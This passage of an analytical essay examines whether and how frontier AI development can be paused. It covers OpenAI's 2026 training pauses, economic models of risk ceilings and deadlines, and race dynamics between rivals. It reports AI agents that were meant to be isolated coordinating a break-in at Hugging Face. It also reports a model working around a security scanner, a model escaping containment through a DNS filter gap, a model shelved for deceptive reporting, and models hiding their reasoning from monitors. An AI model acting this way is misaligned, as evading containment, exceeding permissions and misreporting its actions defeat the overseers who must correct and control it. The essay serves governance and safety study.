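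Another response is to choose the plan with the best worst case. Taken literally, this ignores probability altogether and would forbid building even if the danger were one in a billion. A more moderate version accepts a range of priors and picks the plan with the highest expected value at the least favourable one. If reasonable people put the danger anywhere from 0.5 to 50 percent, the choices look like this:

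| Plan | If the danger is 0.5% | If the danger is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.98 | −1.50 |
| Test, and build only after a pass | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 |

Testing first has the best worst case, and it gives up only about 0.08 if the optimists are right. But if the range reached 60 percent, testing first would be worth −0.12 at that end, and a worst-case rule would mean never building. Such a rule in effect gives the decision to whoever holds the most pessimistic view that people still consider reasonable, so a single, more pessimistic expert could make society give up a project worth 0.89 on the optimists' view.

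Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limits do not solve this problem. The limits protect society against the worst that a company might learn or want, but Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator and the company start with the same prior. Regulators with different priors would set different limits.

People who disagree on a prior may still agree on a policy. Suppose an optimist puts the danger at 1 percent and a pessimist puts it at 50 percent. After a pass on the good test, their estimates would fall to 0.2 and 18 percent, and both would build. After two independent failures, their estimates would rise to 39 and 98 percent, and both would stop. Mixed results would still divide them. A single failure would raise their estimates to 7 and 89 percent, and a pass on a second test would then lower them only to 2 and 64 percent, so the optimist would build and the pessimist would not.

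## Have AI developers stopped when they saw warning signs?

OpenAI stopped parts of its most advanced work several times in 2026 after its models misbehaved. It announced two training pauses, one lasting two weeks and the other 11 days, and decided for itself when to resume. These cases matter because tests like the one in the build-or-test example are useful only if somebody acts on the results.

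### What the companies had promised

Several AI developers had promised in advance to stop under certain conditions. Under the if-then commitments in their safety policies, a company whose model reaches a dangerous level of ability must have particular safeguards in place before going further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of these policies, lists commitments to halt development if a worrying ability appears before the safeguards are ready. Such promises are useful because a company sets its limits before it has a finished model to sell.

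OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two main levels of ability in dangerous fields such as hacking. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, top management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

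Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level. The company decided on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have reached it in cybersecurity, and confirmed this on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, with the right tools and access the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI kept developing Astra and prepared to release it with stronger safeguards.

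Continuing did not break the rule, because the framework requires safeguards rather than a stop, and OpenAI judges which safeguards are sufficient. The rule still slowed some work because many Astra training runs and tests had to wait for more secure computer systems. But the threshold gave little warning, since OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems in July, before OpenAI made even its preliminary finding about Astra.

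Companies can also change their own rules. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. In August, OpenAI announced stricter rules, including one that requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results on tasks. Companies that can make such changes within weeks could also weaken their rules that quickly.

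### The break-in and the August pause

The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test of hacking ability. METR (2026) investigated it using data OpenAI shared. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary, quotes this passage and argues that reasonable monitoring would have caught the agents. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on staff use of its models and on its most advanced training runs, and did not monitor every run in which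 a model could use tools.

In another case, OpenAI did stop before any comparable harm occurred. On 20 July it described a model, built for long tasks, that had deliberately worked around a security scanner. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused staff use of the model, wrote tests based on the incidents, and began to monitor whole sequences of actions, because each step could look acceptable on its own. It then restored limited access.

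OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to the break-in. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. It also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its research systems, tested them with simulated attacks and extended its monitoring.

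OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the company announced all this on 18 August. OpenAI wanted to do smaller runs first and gather more evidence that its AI models behaved as intended. This stop was the closest of any in 2026 to the policies in the models of learning, because the restart depended on what researchers found out about the AI models as well as on repairs to the computers around them.

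The new safeguards require extra computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. If half of a company's computing went to monitored work, monitoring would add 10 percent to the total. This works like a mild form of pacing that, unlike a two-week pause, continues for as long as the monitoring does.

### When the automatic shutdown failed

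On 20 September an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filter on DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. It contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff took about two and a half more hours to end the run by hand.

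A month earlier, OpenAI had told its staff to pause a run unless they could establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes. The monitoring worked in September, but the run continued for about two hours longer than this rule allowed.

OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It planned to resume once it had confirmed that its fixes worked and had run more simulated attacks. It also decided to replace the model that had escaped with a new training run that included better alignment training, rather than resume training the old one. This costs more than waiting but avoids building on a model that had already looked for a way around its limits.

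OpenAI has since built a system that tracks research runs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to its *Control Room*. The system is also supposed to stop the models if it fails, which addresses the kind of failure that occurred in September. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and that a run stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has gone online.

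For dangers that still need human judgement, the 35 seconds are a small part of the delay. If an alert takes 15 minutes and staff use their full 30 minutes to assess it, a model can act for 45 minutes before the 35 seconds begin. So earlier detection and a clear rule about who must decide would save more time than a faster switch.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in tests of whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

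This is the clearest case of a company acting on test results instead of waiting for an accident. However, comparing a model with the previous one shows only whether behaviour is getting worse, not whether either model is safe enough.

The decision stopped the release of GPT-6.1 but not the development of better models. OpenAI had expected to launch GPT-6.1 in October, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by the third week of November, so the delay was less than two months.

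| What OpenAI stopped | Warning sign | How long | What would let work resume | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some reinforcement learning, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible Critical ability | Two weeks | Stronger research systems and wider monitoring | METR investigated the break-in; OpenAI decided when to resume |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Still on hold on 18 August | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs | OpenAI |
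| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model's escape from a restricted environment | 20 September to 1 October | Working fixes and more simulated attacks | OpenAI, which published an incident report |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results than its predecessor in two kinds of test | Permanently for this version | A later model that met the standard | OpenAI |

### From stopping after an alarm to asking for proof

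The August and September pauses followed a default of carrying on until something went wrong. OpenAI has begun to move towards the opposite default. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of past incidents.

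Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, like those for aircraft and nuclear power stations. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. A documentation requirement can therefore start well before anyone knows how to write a convincing safety case. How much danger the requirement prevents will depend on how often reviewers reject weak cases.

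OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and release, and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. This is better than reviewing models only before release, since the July break-in and the September escape both happened inside the company. But OpenAI conducts the reviews itself, even though it wants to use the models.

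Outsiders have seen mainly the evidence that OpenAI chose to share or that they found themselves. METR needed OpenAI's data for its investigation. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website in June, and that the authorities learned of it only in September. The research group Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. In August OpenAI wrote that it intended to involve outside organisations in its safety work, but the main evidence that it stopped training when it said it did still comes from OpenAI.

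The law covers part of this gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses severe risks under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act. These assessments cover released models, but they cover internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. The research model that escaped in September was internal, so it matters a great deal whether rules like these cover internal models.

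### A warning from OpenAI's chief scientist

In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September between the two pauses, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

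Pachocki's main reason is that AI is becoming harder to monitor, as AISI also found. OpenAI has relied heavily on reading models' written reasoning. Models now mix that reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise those messages, and supervision can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Models are also learning to manipulate their own reasoning. Pachocki hopes that researchers can solve these problems, but he expects AI progress to be limited more and more by how confident developers can be in their monitoring.

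He takes the case for speed seriously. The best argument he sees for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AIs, for example by securing computer systems while there is still time. Although he thinks AI that improves itself calls for extreme caution, he writes that OpenAI is directing its research towards it because the company sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

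The warning is credible partly because it goes against the interests of a company that sells AI, and partly because Pachocki can see test results and unreleased models that outsiders cannot. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in August that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", Axios reports. Pachocki knows less about other companies' models, though. His statement also cannot work as an if-then commitment, because he said only "much longer" and gave no date or measurable condition.

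### Would a longer pause hold?

The 2026 cases show that a single company can pause briefly on its own. OpenAI stopped expensive work, accepted the delay and started again, which is good evidence against the claim that a leading developer could never stop. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI also says that pausing hurt its competitive position.

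A pause of months or years would be much harder. The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, while the shortest pause that Bostrom often recommends is 3.6 months, more than four times as long. OpenAI's pauses could be short because engineers knew how to fix most of the problems, such as a gap in a filter. Nobody knows how long it would take to show that a superintelligent system shares human goals, so a company waiting for that evidence could not promise its investors or staff a date for resuming.

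A two-week pause is weak evidence that a company would accept a much longer one, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a company would keep to a year-long pause if the evidence called for it. Suppose also that companies willing to do this take a two-week pause after a serious incident 95 percent of the time, and that other companies take one 70 percent of the time because they too want to repair their systems. Seeing the short pause then raises the 20 percent only to 25 percent. A refusal to pause even for two weeks would have lowered it to 4 percent, so OpenAI's behaviour mainly rules out the worst case.

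The evidence for an industry-wide pause is even weaker. Axios reports that when OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require one. In a later review, METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited abilities, which gives Anthropic's argument only limited support. Both companies had slowed some releases or offered new models to selected partners first, but neither had stopped developing more capable AI.

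## Can a government promise both a limit on danger and a limit on delay?

A government that paces AI development might make two promises. One is a risk ceiling, which caps the hazard of catastrophe in any month. The other is a development deadline, which sets the latest date by which AI must reach each level of ability, so that a rival cannot take the lead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out the conditions under which one policy can meet both.

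The answer depends mainly on safety productivity, which is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the danger. If it is low, meeting a strict limit on danger could take years. Nobody has measured safety productivity, so Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how low it could be before the two promises conflict.

### The scenario

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a worked example covering the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the example, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. If the government capped each company's risk on the advice of outside assessors, the chance might fall to about 40 percent. The group also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped.

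The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about the speed and danger of this period and offers the figures only as an example. Gan's results therefore follow from one group's judgments and some added assumptions, and are not estimates of the real danger.

In the model, a lab normally spends half of its compute on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on serving customers. Its compute doubles every six months, and better AI speeds up the research. Progress accelerates so much that the second half of the rise in capability takes only the last three months. Three-quarters of the danger of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, also falls in those months. Half of the danger is state risk, which comes from having a model of a given ability, and half is step risk, which comes from building a stronger one.

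Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies every later hazard by e^(−S). Raising S by ln 2, or about 0.69, halves the hazard. Gan sets the productivity of this research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the total risk from 75 to 40 percent. At this productivity, a month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The fit is loose, because the AI Futures Project's 40 percent refers to a system of risk assessment, not to such a pause.

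The deadline allows 12 months of delay. The ceiling on danger is a hazard of 4.92 percent a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. The AI Futures Project suggests 1 percent per company and admits that even this is enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

### Why safety research may be too slow

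Gan finds the minimum time that any plan needs in four steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would carry a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. S must therefore reach ln 57, about 4.05, by the time that model exists.
2. Half of the usual learning needs no compute of its own, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety. Raising that share from 5 to 100 percent makes learning only 2.74 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × √20). S can therefore grow by at most 0.236 a month.
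3. Dividing 4.05 by 0.236 gives a minimum of 17.2 months.
4. The deadline allows 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. If productivity is only a fraction of the fitted value, the minimum is 17.2 months divided by that fraction. It exceeds 30 months when the fraction is below 0.57.

No schedule can avoid this limit, because the knowledge has to exist before the final model does. At half the fitted productivity, for instance, learning would take at least 34.4 months, so the government would have to extend the deadline by more than four months or raise the ceiling to at least 0.082 a month. The cap in *Technology Speed Limits* avoids this conflict because it has no deadline, so it can stay in place for as long as the evidence is bad.

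Passing the test does not guarantee that a plan exists, because the second step assumes that all compute goes to safety research throughout, which would leave none for building the final model.

### Learn first, then replay

Gan also describes a plan that does work if productivity is somewhat higher. For the first year, the lab stops capability research, stops serving customers and puts all its compute into safety research. Its compute quadruples over that year, so it can then follow the full-speed path with an eighth of its compute, the same amount as half of what it had at the start. The other seven-eighths stay in safety research, and every level of capability arrives exactly 12 months later than it would have at full speed.

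At 0.69 of the fitted productivity, the first year raises S by 1.96 and the replay raises it by another 2.78, for a total of 4.74, which is just enough to stay under the ceiling. That total is higher than 4.05 because a lab moving at full speed also faces step risk, which doubles the final hazard and so requires one more halving. Between 0.57 and 0.69, it is unclear whether any plan can keep both promises.

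With productivity at 0.69, this plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, while full speed would carry a risk of about 88 percent. Gan compares the 8 percent with 75 percent, which is the full-speed risk at the fitted productivity, so the plan removes more danger than the comparison suggests. At the fitted productivity, the plan would leave a risk of only 2 percent.

Customers get no service for 30 months, so they lose all the value they would have received in the first two years. Over five years they lose only 13 percent, because service returns to normal after month 30, when the lab has far more compute and better models. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling throughout, but a company with no revenue for 30 months might be unable to pay for that growth. The plan would also leave only the developer with access to the most capable AI, which could make a new world order more likely.

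The plan would still work if compute grew somewhat more slowly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's data centre capacity tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, and that the company's forecast implies growth of about 2.5 times a year to 2027. If compute grew 2.5-fold in the first year instead of fourfold, the replay would need 20 percent of the compute for capability research instead of 12.5 percent. Safety learning during the replay would be only about 4 percent slower, because extra safety compute has strongly diminishing returns.

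A more serious weakness is that the plan relies on early lessons still applying to much stronger models. If half of the knowledge became useless as models grew stronger, the plan would need 1.07 times the fitted productivity instead of 0.69 times. Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little suggests that such losses could be large.

Better evidence would reduce the loss from keeping the promises. If the government could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, 7.5 months of learning would be enough. The lab could then give customers 39 percent of its compute during the replay, and the five-year loss would fall to 4.1 percent. But the risk at the fitted productivity would be 8 percent, only just meeting the ceiling, compared with 2 percent after the full year of learning.

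### When is a pause most useful?

Another month of waiting lowers the total hazard by about

m × A − w,

where m is the knowledge gained in a month, A is the hazard still to come and w is the monthly hazard of the model the lab already has. At the start, with the usual safety share, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It turns negative after month 15.9, when the current model is dangerous and little later danger remains for new knowledge to reduce.

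In Gan's main case, a 12-month pause works best at the beginning. If the lab moves its capability research compute to safety during the pause, then follows the path it would have taken without one, the risk falls from 75 to 15 percent. Bostrom instead advises hurrying first and pausing later, because he assumes that safety research works better on more advanced systems.

Gan tests that assumption too. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, an immediate pause is still best. If half of the early knowledge also loses its value, pausing after 9.2 months is best, but it only lowers the risk to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

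A pause can greatly reduce total risk and still let the risk in some months exceed the promised ceiling. If productivity triples and knowledge fades, an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months to keep monthly risk within a ceiling of 0.0492. With a looser ceiling of 0.15, a 12-month pause works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, the lab learns too little that will still apply to the final models, and if it starts later, the lab has already exceeded the ceiling.

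### How the other rules compare

Gan also compares six simpler rules, most of them based on the AI Futures Project's options for the United States. All except the safety floor delay development by up to a year. The table shows the total risk of catastrophe under each rule. For each level of productivity, the model adjusts the underlying danger so that developing at full speed always carries a 75 percent risk.

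| Rule | What the lab does | Risk at fitted productivity | Risk at a quarter of it | Risk if safety research does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Gives safety 25% of compute and customers about 67%, leaving about 8% for capability research | 16.4% | 59.7% | 80.4% |
| Pause with safety research | Moves capability compute to safety for a year | 20.2% | 54.2% | 70.1% |
| Safety floor | Raises safety to 25%, all taken from customers | 45.9% | 67.6% | 75.0% |
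| Pause without safety research | Gives customers all compute for a year | 62.7% | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| Risk ceiling alone | Goes at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, then slows just enough to stay there | 64.5% | 99.5% | Development never finishes |
| Lagged research models | Uses only older AI to help with capability research | 68.2% | 87.1% | 91.8% |

The rules that put much more compute into safety research early do best. But compute floors can raise the risk if that research achieves nothing, because slower development means more months of state risk at each level. Pauses lower the risk slightly even then, because the lab resumes with more compute and passes through the most dangerous levels faster. This helps only if faster steps are not more dangerous.

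The ceiling does badly on its own because the lab does not slow down until month 13 and then spends many months at the highest hazard the rule allows. Thirty months at a monthly hazard of 0.0492 would add up to a 77 percent risk, more than at full speed, so a cap on monthly danger does little to limit the total. Learn-then-replay meets the same ceiling with far less risk because it builds up knowledge before the danger arrives.

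These results seem to contradict the AI Futures Project, which prefers risk limits to compute floors if the government can run them well. It argues that floors add most of their time at low levels of capability, whereas time is more valuable later, when smarter AI can help with alignment. Changing the model's assumptions gives this argument partial support. If safety research becomes three times as productive, the ceiling alone cuts the risk by 65 points and the floors by 63. If learning depends on total safety compute instead of its share, the figures are 74 and 71. Which rule is better therefore depends on whether later safety research is much more productive, which is uncertain.

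Compute floors fix the dates, but the risk then depends on productivity. If the government instead sets a ceiling on the monthly hazard, the dates depend on productivity. Keeping the original ceiling would lengthen the delay from 12 months to 25 if productivity were half the fitted value, and to 52 if it were a quarter.

A government that wants no delay at all could still do better than a constant safety floor. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that customers should give up services for extra safety work mostly early on, when the lab has less compute and weaker models to offer them. Starting with more than a third of compute in safety and returning to 5 percent by the halfway point cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months. A constant safety share that causes the same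 loss of services leaves a risk of 58 percent.

### If nobody can measure the danger, or the lab disobeys

A limit on danger works only if someone can measure the danger. The AI Futures Project proposes giving several outside groups the same access as employees and taking a weighted average of their risk estimates. It warns that companies would press these assessors to call their AI safe, and that a government could use their judgments to punish a company it disliked. Compute floors leave less room for such abuse because they apply equally to every company.

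Misjudging the hazard does less harm than misjudging productivity, because equal additions to knowledge reduce the hazard by the same proportion. If the true hazard were ten times as high as assessed, S would have to be higher by ln 10, or about 2.3, and the lowest workable productivity would rise from 0.57 to 0.90 of the fitted value. If productivity were instead a tenth of the fitted value, the minimum learning time would rise from 17 months to more than 14 years.

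Rules about compute require deciding what counts as safety work, a problem that Mowshowitz raised. During the replay, the lab has seven times as much compute in safety as in capability research. Secretly moving an eighth of the total from safety to capability research would double the compute for capability research and make that research about 40 percent faster. Companies do not yet keep the accounts that an auditor would need. Anthropic estimates that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, but Gan notes that the figure relies on best-effort labels.

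The AI Futures Project would have companies publish the work they do with the compute they are required to spend on safety. A company that used that compute for capability research would then pay the full cost and share the results with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them. The group would therefore start with a requirement of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raise it once the system worked.

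Companies can also weaken a rule without breaking it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing companies that choose their own speed. In the model, requiring them to spend at least 25 percent of their compute on safety would cut the risk from 75 to 46 percent if they kept half of their compute in capability research. But they would raise that share to 75 percent, leaving no compute for customers, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. To get the full benefit of a safety floor, a government therefore has to limit capability research as well. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that growing compute also makes cheating between countries faster.

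### Other starting risks, and danger that continues

Many people put the starting risk far below 75 percent. Gan cites a forecasting group that gave a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates for extreme outcomes were 5 to 10 percent. Rerunning the scenario at 25, 10 and 5 percent gives the same two limits on productivity, 0.57 and 0.69.

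This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reruns lower the ceiling as the starting risk falls. At a 5 percent starting risk, the ceiling is 0.0018 a month, and the final model's unprotected hazard is still 57 times as high. If the government instead kept the ceiling at 0.0492, the same four steps would give a minimum productivity of 0.35 at a 25 percent starting risk and 0.11 at 5 percent. People who think AI is less dangerous can therefore expect the two promises to be much easier to keep, unless they also want a lower ceiling.

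A slower takeoff changes the limits less. If full-speed development took 36 months instead of 18, no plan could work below 0.50 of the fitted productivity, and learn-then-replay would work down to 0.59. But customers would go without service for 48 months and lose 43 percent of five-year value.

The most important assumption may be that the danger ends when AI surpasses top human experts, for example because that AI helps align its successors. If the final model instead stays dangerous and becomes safer only as ordinary safety research continues, Gan's formula for that case raises the risk under learn-then-replay from 2 to about 5 percent at the fitted productivity, and from 8 to about 39 percent at 0.69. The risk under the constant safety share paid for by customers rises from 58 to 99 percent, because the lab reaches the final model with much less safety knowledge than under learn-then-replay.

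## How do rivals change the answer?

In models with a single decision-maker, development stops when the decision-maker does. A company or country with rivals may only give them the lead by stopping. In the build-or-test example with a 30 percent probability of danger, society should stop once the chance that superintelligence arrives within a year exceeds 5.6 percent. If half of that chance comes from a rival that will continue anyway, stopping prevents only half of the untested launches, and the threshold doubles to about 11 percent. The threshold remains 5.6 percent if the rival would stop too.

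### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries that are each able to deploy a superintelligent system. Let V be the value of the system if it is safe, π the probability that it is safe, D the harm that a catastrophe would do to each country, and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, a country expects:

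- πV − (1 − π)D − I if it deploys first
- −(1 − π)D if its rival deploys first

The expected harm, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines because a catastrophe hurts both countries whoever causes it. It therefore cancels when a country compares leading with following, so the country deploys as soon as πV exceeds I, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

If π is 80 percent, D is 20 and I is 1, each country will try to deploy first once V passes 1.25. When V is 5, for example, deploying first is worth −1 and following is worth −4. Both countries therefore rush, although both would be better off if neither deployed.

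A country with no rival would wait until V reached 6.25, where deployment breaks even. A planner acting for both countries would wait until 11.25, because it counts the harm to both. Rivals start racing at 1.25, and Tan calls the range from there to 6.25 the "suicide region". If D were 100 instead of 20, the region would extend to 26.25, but the race would still start at 1.25. Nuclear deterrence avoids this problem because a country that does not strike first can usually expect to survive, so the harm from a war counts only against striking.

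Mistrust makes the race worse. Suppose each country thinks its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent, so at least one must be wrong about whose system is safer. Each would believe that going first lowers the chance of a harm of 20 by 10 percentage points, which is worth 2. That is more than the cost of deployment, so each would deploy even if its system had no other value.

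Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to guarantee the follower 44 percent of the value, in which case neither country would deploy before V reached the planner's 11.25. The second is to require countries to deposit money that they would lose if they deployed a system without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be twice the harm that the catastrophe would do to one country. Tan concedes that nobody could pay that much, but a smaller deposit would still delay deployment.

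A limited AI disaster could slow the race, although Tan argues that it would not, because it would only make people expect a larger D. The disaster could also lower their estimate of π, and a fall from 80 to 40 percent would double the value at which the race starts. It might also convince each government that the other now wants to stop.

### Companies that trade safety for speed

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), the rivals are companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each company divides limited resources between safety and speed, which raises its chance of being first. When the same total resources are split among more companies, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

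In the model, achieving AGI has a positive expected value for the companies as long as the market is below a critical size. Above that size, the expected value is negative, but the companies race anyway.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the winner gains 10, every company loses 40 in a catastrophe, and the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent plus one percentage point for each company. With five companies, the risk is 20 percent and AGI is worth nothing on average, even to the winner. With six, it is worth −0.5. If one of the six withdrew, it would gain 0.4 from the lower risk but lose 1.3 by giving up its one-in-six chance of winning, so it stays in the race.

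Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the danger reverses when the market reaches the critical size. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds* explains that in a market with few companies, extra resources may improve safety because developers can put more into it. Limiting computing power in such a market could therefore make AI less safe. A company that credibly commits to a slower, safer approach should lead its competitors to slow down.

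Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* suggests that, in the AI Futures Project's 18-month scenario, a common rule that maximises the three racing companies' joint payoff would stretch development to 69 months and cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 4 percent. It also suggests that if only one company adopted this slower pace, its rivals would slow down only part of the way.

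Gan attributes about two-thirds of the difference in risk to the contest for first place. The rest arises because each company bears only part of the danger it creates. The White House Accord changes neither incentive, since it sets no limit on speed. If every company published its capability research immediately, the contest would end because none could get ahead, but foreign rivals could use the research too.

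Competition can slow development as well as speed it up. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments, but that a race to the bottom is more likely when the companies' technologies are similar.

### When restraint is in each side's interest

Whether countries should race depends on how dangerous the race is. Suppose two equally capable countries can each pause or race. If both pause, each gets 0. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to the rival is worth −3, and a catastrophe is worth −9 to both. Each system a country builds has the same independent probability of causing a catastrophe. The table gives one country's expected payoff when that probability is 5, 15 and 30 percent, in that order.

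| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 0; 0; 0 | −3.3; −3.9; −4.8 |
| Country races | 0.5; −0.5; −2.0 | −1.8; −3.2; −5.1 |

At 5 percent, racing is better whatever the rival does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries race and each gets −1.8, although both would prefer a mutual pause. At 15 percent, each country does best by copying the other, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. At 30 percent, pausing is better whatever the rival does. The best strategy changes at 10 and 25 percent.

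The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a simpler version in which only the first system to arrive can cause a catastrophe. A mutual pause is then stable if the probability of catastrophe is above W/(W + D), where W is the gain from winning and D is the harm from a catastrophe. The threshold is 10 percent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The harm from losing does not affect the threshold, because a country cannot lose to a rival that is pausing.

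In the essay's version, however, a mutual race is also stable unless catastrophe is certain. A country that drops out does not reduce the danger, so the harm cancels out of its decision, as in Tan's model. Restraint becomes the only stable outcome in the table because a second racer adds a second dangerous system.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar result with a different kind of pause. A country that pauses in their model puts safety first and may still win, while a country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything and the outcome depends strongly on capability, their formulas give these results:

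- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, only racing is stable.
- If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, racing and pausing are both stable.
- If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, only pausing is stable.

If the loser keeps 30 percent of the prize, the two limits fall to 0.8 and 5.9, so sharing the benefits helps here too. When one country is far ahead, it may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the country behind may race because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

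Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more damaging, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence is mainly expert statements, polls, and the summits and safety institutes of 2023 and 2024. It shows growing concern, but a moratorium would depend on how leaders judge the danger, and Trump has since refused to slow down.

### What happens if one side holds back?

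Tan's pessimism comes mainly from assuming that the rival will advance whatever the other country does, which leaves only the right-hand column of the table. If the rival were willing to wait, a country in Tan's example with V at 5 would get −1 by deploying and 0 by holding back, so it should hold back. The same payoffs can therefore support either a race or a mutual pause.

Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way, so it is too late to deter the rival from advancing. That claim about governments needs evidence, and Rendall and colleagues doubt it. They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and they don't think China's public behaviour clearly suggests that it wants to reach superintelligence first. They add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. A secret Chinese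 programme might look the same from outside, but they warn that American talk of a race could itself persuade China to start one.

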